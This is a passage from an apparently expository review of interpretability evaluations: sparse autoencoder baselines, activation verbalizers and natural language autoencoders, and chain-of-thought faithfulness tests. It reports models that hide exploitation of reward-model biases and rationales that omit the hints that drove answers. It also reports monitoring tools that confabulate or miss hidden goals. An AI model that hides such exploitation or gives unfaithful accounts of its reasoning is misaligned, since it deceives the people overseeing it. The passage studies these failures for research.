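This null model serves a different purpose from a random transformer. In every version, the activations contain whatever Gemma learned, so if the fully trained SAE scores no better than a frozen one, learning the dictionary has added nothing that the score can detect. One frozen SAE had a feature for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A random dictionary can have such a feature if the trained network already gives those words similar activations.

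According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on the accuracy of feature names (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as the topic of a news article. In causal editing, researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as its language.

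The first and third of these figures come from the soft-frozen decoder baseline, and the second comes from the frozen decoder baseline. The full results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma are more mixed.

| Dictionary | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
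| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had names that scored above 0.7. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. So it is too strong to say that the fully frozen versions match trained SAEs, though the trained SAEs' advantage in probing is small for a method that is supposed to have found the network's own concepts.

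The soft-frozen decoder does better but is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any entry starting within reach of a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But an entry doesn't have to reach a direction to be useful. A cosine of 0.8 allows it to be

0.8 × (its random start) + 0.6 × (any direction at right angles to that start).

If training chooses the free part well, the entry has a cosine of 0.6 with something the network represents, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which shrinks the free part to 0.31, causal editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64. Those scores are still respectable for such a constrained dictionary. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on sparse probing or name scores, and somewhat weaker evidence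 against relying on causal editing.

A dictionary can even do well in sparse probing without being trained on any text. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) took one directly from the weights that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its last activation into a score for each possible next token. This dictionary reached 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. Those weights link directions to words, so this kind of benchmark may mostly measure which words a document contains.

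### Which features recur with new seeds, texts and amounts of data

Researchers can also train a second SAE on the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the SAE's random starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

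Features with good names did not always recur in the other dictionary. One feature, named as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87, but its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. Because both dictionaries were trained on the same network and text, Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses. SAEs trained with the older activity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did.

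Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to see what the recurring features have in common. About half of the features turned up in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. The rare ones were mostly about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their names, compared with 11% for the recurring ones. A typical rare feature was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a typical recurring one covered "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

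Removing some of the recurring features also harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions more than removing four times as many rare ones, a ratio meant to make up for how seldom the rare ones are active. The rare features still had some structure. They lay in much the same low-dimensional region in every run, though each SAE seemed to use different directions to describe it. More training didn't remove them, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

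When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of recurring features fell sharply, although many names still scored well. Recurrence therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones where name scores do not. The drop is a little surprising, because a feature for a single token should be easy to find again. Each run may have learned features for different tokens, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionaries had only 16,384 entries.

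All 96 SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order, so a phrase that is common in that text could produce a feature every time. Ruling this out requires changing the text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text the model had written, hoping to avoid features specific to an outside corpus. For Pythia 2.8B, two runs on the model's own text shared 29% of their features, while two runs on FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike its training data, shared 13%. Runs on ordinary web text usually shared at least as large a proportion as runs on the model's own text, for example 58% against 55% for Llama 3.2 1B. The variety of the text therefore seems to matter more than whether the model wrote it.

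In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and counted how many features had a close match in an SAE trained on 500 million.

| Tokens | Matched, BatchTopK | Matched, with activity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. At 25 million tokens, the SAEs already preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are the same. Name scores did not improve consistently with more text. Choosing activations that were far apart from each other, instead of at random, raised name scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse.

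Even the modest figures in the table may overstate how much the network determines the features. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries. Among thousands of entries, this would be very unlikely unless both runs began with the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions stay close to their starting points early in training, so a shared start could produce matches by itself.

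These studies replace or shrink the whole corpus. To test a single feature's name, a study would remove only the passages that fit that name, train a new SAE on the rest, and look for the old direction. If the new SAE finds the direction but it now gets a different name, the old name described the corpus. If the new SAE doesn't find it, the result is unclear, because an SAE can't find a direction that its training text never activates.

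### In defence of dictionary features

Heap and colleagues say their results don't show that SAEs fail on trained networks. A random network does compute something, if only by keeping tokens distinct, and an SAE that finds a "Stark" feature in it has described that network correctly. But if so, finding an equally readable feature in a trained network is no evidence that the network learned anything.

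Average scores can also hide good features. Suppose 90 of every 100 features respond to single tokens and have names that score 0.9, whether or not the network is trained. If the other ten score 0.9 in the trained network and 0.6 in the random one, the averages are 0.90 and 0.87. That is a difference of only 0.03, although the scores of the ten features of interest differ by 0.3.

Better tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored each feature on passages written to fit its name, then repeated the test with other features' names. With the wrong names, random directions and single neurons still scored 36–66%, because they are active on almost any text, while SAE features scored 2–4%, a difference that testing only the right names would have missed.

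The best evidence for individual features comes from interventions, such as replacing the Texas feature with one for California and getting "Sacramento". The soft-frozen dictionary's success at causal editing doesn't refute this, because that test learns which of tens of thousands of features to copy, and a large set of nearly random directions can probably be combined to produce almost any edit. It is harder to produce an edit with only a few such directions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, Makelov and colleagues tried edits with few features on how GPT-2 predicts which person a sentence should name next, and a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

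### Checking a single feature

Heap and colleagues list a feature of the trained Pythia 6.9B named "nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business". The three passages that activate it most strongly mention the Economic Development Transportation Fund, the Williamsburg Economic Development Authority and the Economic Development Corporation, and it is active on the word "Development". Someone who wanted to rely on this feature could check it with the following tests, starting with those that take the least effort.

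1. Write down a duller rival name, here "the word 'Development' after 'Economic'", and test both names on passages where they disagree. A paragraph about rising wages that avoids the word should activate the feature only if the broad name is right. Passages about child development would show whether "Economic" matters at all.
2. Collect its strongest passages again from novels, computer code and news, along with some passages that activate it only moderately. Compute its token entropy on each set.
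3. Score the name against names taken from other features. Also run random strings of tokens through the network, since Cho and colleagues treat a feature as fake if it is active on more than a tenth of such input.
4. Suppress the feature while the model continues a text about economic policy, and compare the effect with that of suppressing other features that are equally active. If the broad name is right, the model should get worse at predicting economic terms in general. If only the word after "Development" changes, the feature probably helps to complete the names of agencies.
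5. Train another SAE from different starting weights, and one on text without any economic development agencies, and look for a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7.
6. Repeat the naming and scoring on a random Pythia and with a frozen dictionary, and compare the feature with the best ones found there that respond to as many different tokens.

The feature might respond only to the phrase "Economic Development", in every corpus and every SAE, and help the model predict "Authority" or "Corporation". It would then be a sound explanation of a small part of the model, but its name would be misleading. An auditor who wanted to know how the model reasons about the economy would need other evidence.

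## Testing written descriptions of activations

A verbalizer writes its description from the activation itself, not from passages that activate a feature. Its descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features but harder to check, because a language model can write fluently about almost anything, including guesses.

### From activation to text

Researchers run a target model on a text, copy activations from one of its layers, and insert them into a verbalizer, which is usually a copy of the same model. The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training. Researchers give the verbalizer an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", with the activation inserted, and the verbalizer continues it. They often try every layer of the verbalizer and count a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer.

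Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer on LatentQA, a set of questions about activations with known answers. For example, the target model is instructed to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer learns to answer questions about the assistant's tone from the activations alone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added more kinds of training, including yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the point where the activations came from. They call the resulting verbalizer an activation oracle, and it can answer any question a user types. They insert an activation v by adding it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

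h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|.

The scaling gives v the same length as h.

All this training requires someone to know the right answers. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not. An NLA has a verbalizer, which describes an activation h in a short text, and a reconstructor, which sees only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. The two train together to bring ĥ close to h. Their score is the fraction of variance explained:

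FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Text inversion and the verbalizer's own knowledge

Suppose the target model processes a sentence about the United States, and a verbalizer that receives its activations correctly names the country's currency. The activations may have encoded the dollar, or the verbalizer may have recovered the words "United States" from them and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge. In the second case, called text inversion, the verbalizer would give the same answer even if the target model had never learned what a dollar is.

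Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this could account for published results. They used six kinds of questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses or which constellation a star belongs to. As a control, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the question and the original text, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy.

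| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer reports anything beyond the input. But the control alone doesn't show that the verbalizers worked by inversion, since they did not receive the text and had to get any information about it from the activations.

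Li and colleagues then checked whether inversion works well enough to explain the scores. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct each passage from its activations. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions using only the reconstructed text. It again averaged 0.64, doing better than LIT on which country a food comes from (0.59 against 0.45) and worse on which sport an athlete plays (0.76 against 0.84). With a single activation, the reconstructions were much poorer and the average fell to about 0.3. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with many attempts per question and about 0.1 with one attempt.

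*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses inversion as a method in its own right. A program recovers text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. On questions about the input, the method scored up to 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.49 for the best verbalizer that answers questions directly. "Faithful" in the title means faithful to the input text, not to the model's decision process. The method would still be a useful baseline for auditors, who could ignore anything in a verbalizer's description that the recovered text already contains.

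### PersonaQA

To separate what the target model had learned from what the verbalizer had learned, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts that were absent from the verbalizer's training data. The facts came from their dataset PersonaQA, which consists of biographies of and interviews with invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. They then ran the target on prompts about these people and asked the verbalizer for the attributes.

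In the basic version, the attributes matched what people associate with each name. A shuffled version reassigned the attributes at random, and a fantasy version used made-up names and attributes. The table shows accuracy for Llama on the country of origin.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
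| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT scored 0.72, but a verbalizer can often guess the country after recovering only a name from the activations. When the facts were shuffled so that they no longer fit the names, the score fell sharply. The verbalizers' answers then matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so the answers came from the verbalizers' own associations with the names.

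On the fantasy version, every method scored zero on all six attributes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a verbalizer had to produce invented words it had never seen to score above zero. The activations may also have contained little information about the attributes. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the activations averaged only 0.25.

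That later version allowed a better test. Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer the fantasy facts and then gave it activations from two targets, one that had also learned them and an ordinary Llama that had not. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes:

| Target model | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Had learned the facts | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Had not learned them | 0.37 | 0.27 |

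The ordinary Llama is the null model here, and the verbalizers did at least as well with it as with the target. Their success therefore can't be evidence about the target's knowledge. Some of it was probably luck, since there were so few possible answers.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version to test their oracles. On three open models, the oracles' accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, though the extra training data made no clear difference. The oracles therefore recovered some facts that were not in the text, but missed most of what the target models knew, since the targets themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly. However, the targets did little better than chance when the same questions were rephrased as yes-or-no, so their knowledge may have been too fragile to show up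 reliably in the activations.

### How an NLA learns to write

An NLA's training objective doesn't require its descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. They solved this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would probably be using to predict the next word, and the verbalizer learned to write these lists from the activations. Claude was asked to imagine a model's processing, but it saw only the text, so the lists are explanations of the data. After the warm start, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

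During this training, the descriptions became more informative on five evaluations, which tested, for example, whether they revealed traits of the user. But some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues remark that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five. The evaluations can therefore show which of two NLAs is better, but not whether either one's descriptions contain anything that someone reading only the text would miss.

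The descriptions also contain confabulations, fluent claims that are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage didn't mention. A language model judged that the text supported 64% of the NLA's claims about themes, 28% of those naming a person or thing, and 24% of those giving specific details. The overall rate of false claims hardly changed during training. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for repeated themes. They could check only claims about the input, and claims about what the model is thinking may be more reliable or less so.

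The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) describes adding a fact-checking reward to the training of an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. The reward reduced the number of false names in the descriptions without harming reconstruction. It makes the descriptions more accurate about the input, but they could still be wrong about the model.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

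Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026) proves a version of this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "cat" for "dog" and "dog" for "cat", and the reconstructor swaps the words back before reconstructing the activation. The reconstructions don't change, so no reconstruction score can rule out such a swap, even though a human reader would get every claim about cats and dogs wrong.

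In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. A language model then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
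| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the normal NLA's claims less plausible. The scores may be similar partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it lied about everything else. An NLA that learned to write only the final paragraph, which is about the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the score may therefore come from a limited form of text inversion.

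The same researchers also ended each of Claude's lists with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence within 100 steps. Training seems to remove text that is the same for every activation, but it leaves in false claims that vary with the activation, because the reconstructor can use them.

Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help someone monitoring a model. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model had to pick the true account from among rivals that differed in one or two claims. On a scale where 0% is the result with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is perfect, reading the NLA's description gave 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while reading the transcript gave 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better for working out which conversation an activation came from, with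 gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. For picking the true account, an activation oracle gave a gain of 19%, still far below the transcript.

A transcript doesn't help much with questions about the model's processing, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused its answer. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed its influence.

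### Editing a description to change the output

The best evidence for NLAs comes from interventions and from predictions that researchers could check independently. In one intervention, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed related words such as "carrots". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, though the steering worked only about half the time.

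This edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made that word more likely. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence because the edit didn't name the new answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

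Steering mainly tests the reconstructor. It shows that the reconstructor turns words into directions that affect the model, but not that the original description was true. Someone who had read only the prompt could also have written a description that mentioned rewards for even numbers, and editing that description would presumably have given a similar direction.

Tracing a behaviour to training data avoids this problem. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, and in the Russian example they did so before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. This specific guess could have been wrong, but they searched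 the training data and found such examples.

Their auditing experiment is harder to interpret. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from made-up documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It exploited these biases and hid that it did so. AI agents equipped with an NLA could find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, and the descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study in those documents. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same Haiku, so it may have known about the study already. This matters for the claim that the model was thinking about the study when it wrote a particular answer, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model learned. As in the last PersonaQA test, the missing control is to give the same verbalizer activations from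 an ordinary Haiku.

### The same text through different models

A direct way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text fixed and change the target model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used 12 models, fine-tuned from four original models, that had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the three versions of each original model the same prompts, none of which contained any of the three secret words, and used the verbalizer trained for that original.

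At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions included the target model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion or the verbalizer's own knowledge would have produced the same description for all three versions, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time. The difference therefore came from the target, which was the only thing that changed.

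In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text, which removes what the two share. They first checked that a verbalizer can handle such arithmetic, using combinations like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Depending on the model, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, and almost none contained the subtracted one. They then tested 20 secret words per original model, and the descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't need to write anything.

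These experiments show that verbalizers can report something about a model that isn't in its input. But as with other planted behaviours, the fine-tuning may have left a trace that is easy to read, and a model's ordinary knowledge could be much harder to read. Even when a description names the right word, its other claims may be false.

### Questions about what the model will write next

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful by asking about text the model hadn't written yet. They split a model's chain of thought in two, gave an oracle activations from the first part only, and had another language model write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer by reading the first. Training on these questions instead of LatentQA raised the oracle's score on AObench, their set of tests for activation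 oracles, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With activations from several layers and other changes, the score reached 0.435.

One AObench test takes activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers about them differ. An oracle that recovers only those tokens will fail. But activations also contain information about earlier text, so an oracle that recovers that text could pass.

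In one task, the oracle of Karvonen and colleagues did better with Qwen3-8B's last 50 activations than an ordinary Qwen3-8B did with the full text. The task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon its line of reasoning. The oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 with those 50 activations and 1.26 with only the last one. It matched the ordinary model when it had about 20.

But the oracle had special training that the ordinary Qwen lacked. Bauer and colleagues once trained a model with the same objective on the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They didn't consider this early run strong evidence. A tie would mean that when the text is available, an oracle has no advantage over a model trained to read it. It would not prove that oracles ignore activations, because the text-only model is a copy of the target and can compute similar activations itself.

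### Missing and uncertain answers

A verbalizer can also fail to report something that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on Qwen3-8B models with secret words. They expected each oracle to specialize in its own model, but it became worse at finding that model's word. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word 94% of the time, oracles trained on models with other secrets 71%, and oracles trained on models with the same secret 35%. Probes could still detect the word inside an oracle that didn't name it. A description that doesn't mention a hidden goal is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, especially if the oracle was trained on that model.

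Oracles also tend to answer when they lack the information to do so. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways of estimating how far to trust an answer on secret-word tasks. Asking the oracle for a confidence number was not useful. For free-text answers, the best measure was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. Using ten samples, Bauer and colleagues found that 46.6% of all answers were correct, compared with 94.3% in the 19.4% of cases where at least eight samples agreed. But agreement only helps detect random errors, because a verbalizer that guesses a person's country from their name could give the same wrong answer 20 times.

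## Testing chain-of-thought rationales with counterfactual inputs

A verbalizer has to infer what it can from another model's activations. A model writes its own chain of thought and can use it while answering, so the chain of thought has a better chance of describing what produced the answer. But it can still explain the data rather than the model. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. Anyone who knows television could have given that reason without access to the model. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

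People often write that they chose something because it is popular, but hardly anyone writes that they chose it because it came first. A language model learns from such text, so it can give the usual reason for a choice regardless of what caused the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table, for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, the method schools teach.

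Many researchers nevertheless treat chains of thought as accounts of a model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. The central claims depended on this assumption in 21.7% of the papers, and in 40% of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Changing one factor

The test that exposed the television example works for any factor in a prompt:

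1. Run the model on the original prompt many times and record the answers and rationales.
2. Change the factor, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.
3. Make an irrelevant edit of the same size to the original prompt and run the model on that too.
4. If the first edit changes the answer much more often than the second, the answer depends on the factor.
5. Check whether the original rationales give the factor as a reason.

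Suppose a model gets 100 multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence saying that a professor thinks the answer is B, and it answers B every time. Researchers then delete the sentence and ask again. Here are some invented results:

| | Rationale credits the professor | Rationale doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes without the sentence | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Answer stays B | 6 | 54 | 60 |

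The rationales credit the professor's opinion in 12 of the 40 cases where it seems to have mattered (30%) and in 6 of the 60 cases where it made no difference (10%). Both rates are needed because a model that credited the professor every time would score 100% on the first without showing which answers depended on the professor. Similarly, when Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to explain other models' verdicts on personal disputes, it always credited the user's stated opinion, whether or not that opinion had changed the verdict.

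Now suppose that deleting an irrelevant sentence of the same length changes 10 of the 100 answers. Some answers are evidently unstable, so only about 30 of the 40 changes are due to the professor. If all 12 acknowledgements fall among those 30, the acknowledgement rate is 40% instead of 30%. Without the control, the researchers would have faulted the model for not mentioning the professor in about 10 cases where the professor didn't affect the answer.

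The test also works in reverse. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors presented as decisive in a rationale and checking whether the answer changes with them. For the television list, a researcher could put an obscure show first and *Phineas and Ferb* last. If fame decides the choice, the model should still pick *Phineas and Ferb*.

### Edits that change too much

Changing only one thing in a text is hard. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B portrayed the character as peace-seeking in 29 of 30 responses, but in 3 of 30 when a fictional name replaced Wilson's. The researchers concluded that the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request. That is plausible, but the new name removes everything the model associates with Wilson, including his party and his role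 in the First World War, so the edit can't show which association mattered.

Some behaviour also changes for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit to the prompt. Researchers may therefore mistake an accident of wording for a cause. To exclude such cases, Karvonen and colleagues had an agent redo each edit from a short description, which can lead to different wording. About 90% of the results held up. They also had a language model flag edits that had changed several things, which removed roughly another tenth.

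### Reordered options and damaged reasoning

Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023. In one experiment, they reordered the options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The position never appeared in the rationales, which were ordinary-sounding arguments for whichever option the model had picked, including wrong ones.

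Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the question fixed and edited the reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of people owned a TV and 24% of those owned at least four. The model originally computed 0.3 × 0.24 = 7.2%, which was correct. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

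The scores below measure how often such an edit changed the answer, averaged over the places where the edit could occur. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Reasoning cut off | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Mixed exams (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
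| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answer with reasoning differed from its answer without reasoning more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on the school science questions. The results on the logic questions show that reasoning can affect answers without improving them.

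These tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is true of the model. Lanham and colleagues point out that a rationale can be faithful even if the model had already settled on the answer. If the answer doesn't change after a mistake is planted in the text, the model may have ignored the text or silently corrected the mistake. Barez and colleagues give an example of the latter, in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13.

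Researchers have since made this test more precise. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps at different positions and removes everything after them to find which position most influences the answer. It also measures the model's internal states, which may help distinguish a model that ignores a mistake from one that corrects it.

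### Hints to reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained further, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (not the group behind the loan and leukaemia experiments) gave two such models exam questions containing hints. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

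*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters made little difference to these rates.

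Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to three other language models. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely worked.

| The hint says that | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
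|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer earlier | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two results for the professor differ by over 40 points because a model can mention an opinion without crediting it. It can write "the professor says B, but let me check" and then find arguments for B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the judge may not. Young (2026) used this in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, to argue that a single faithfulness percentage is not an objective property of a model. The same problem affects comparisons between studies. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with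 39% in the original experiment, and suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a different judge and perhaps an updated version of the model.

The weaker hints may also look worse than they are, because the design has no irrelevant edit for comparison. Each hint went into 5,976 runs. Suppose 3% of those runs, or about 180, would have switched to the hinted option after any edit. The model would have no influence from the hint to acknowledge in those runs, which would make up over a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row but only about 6% of the 3,232 in the last.

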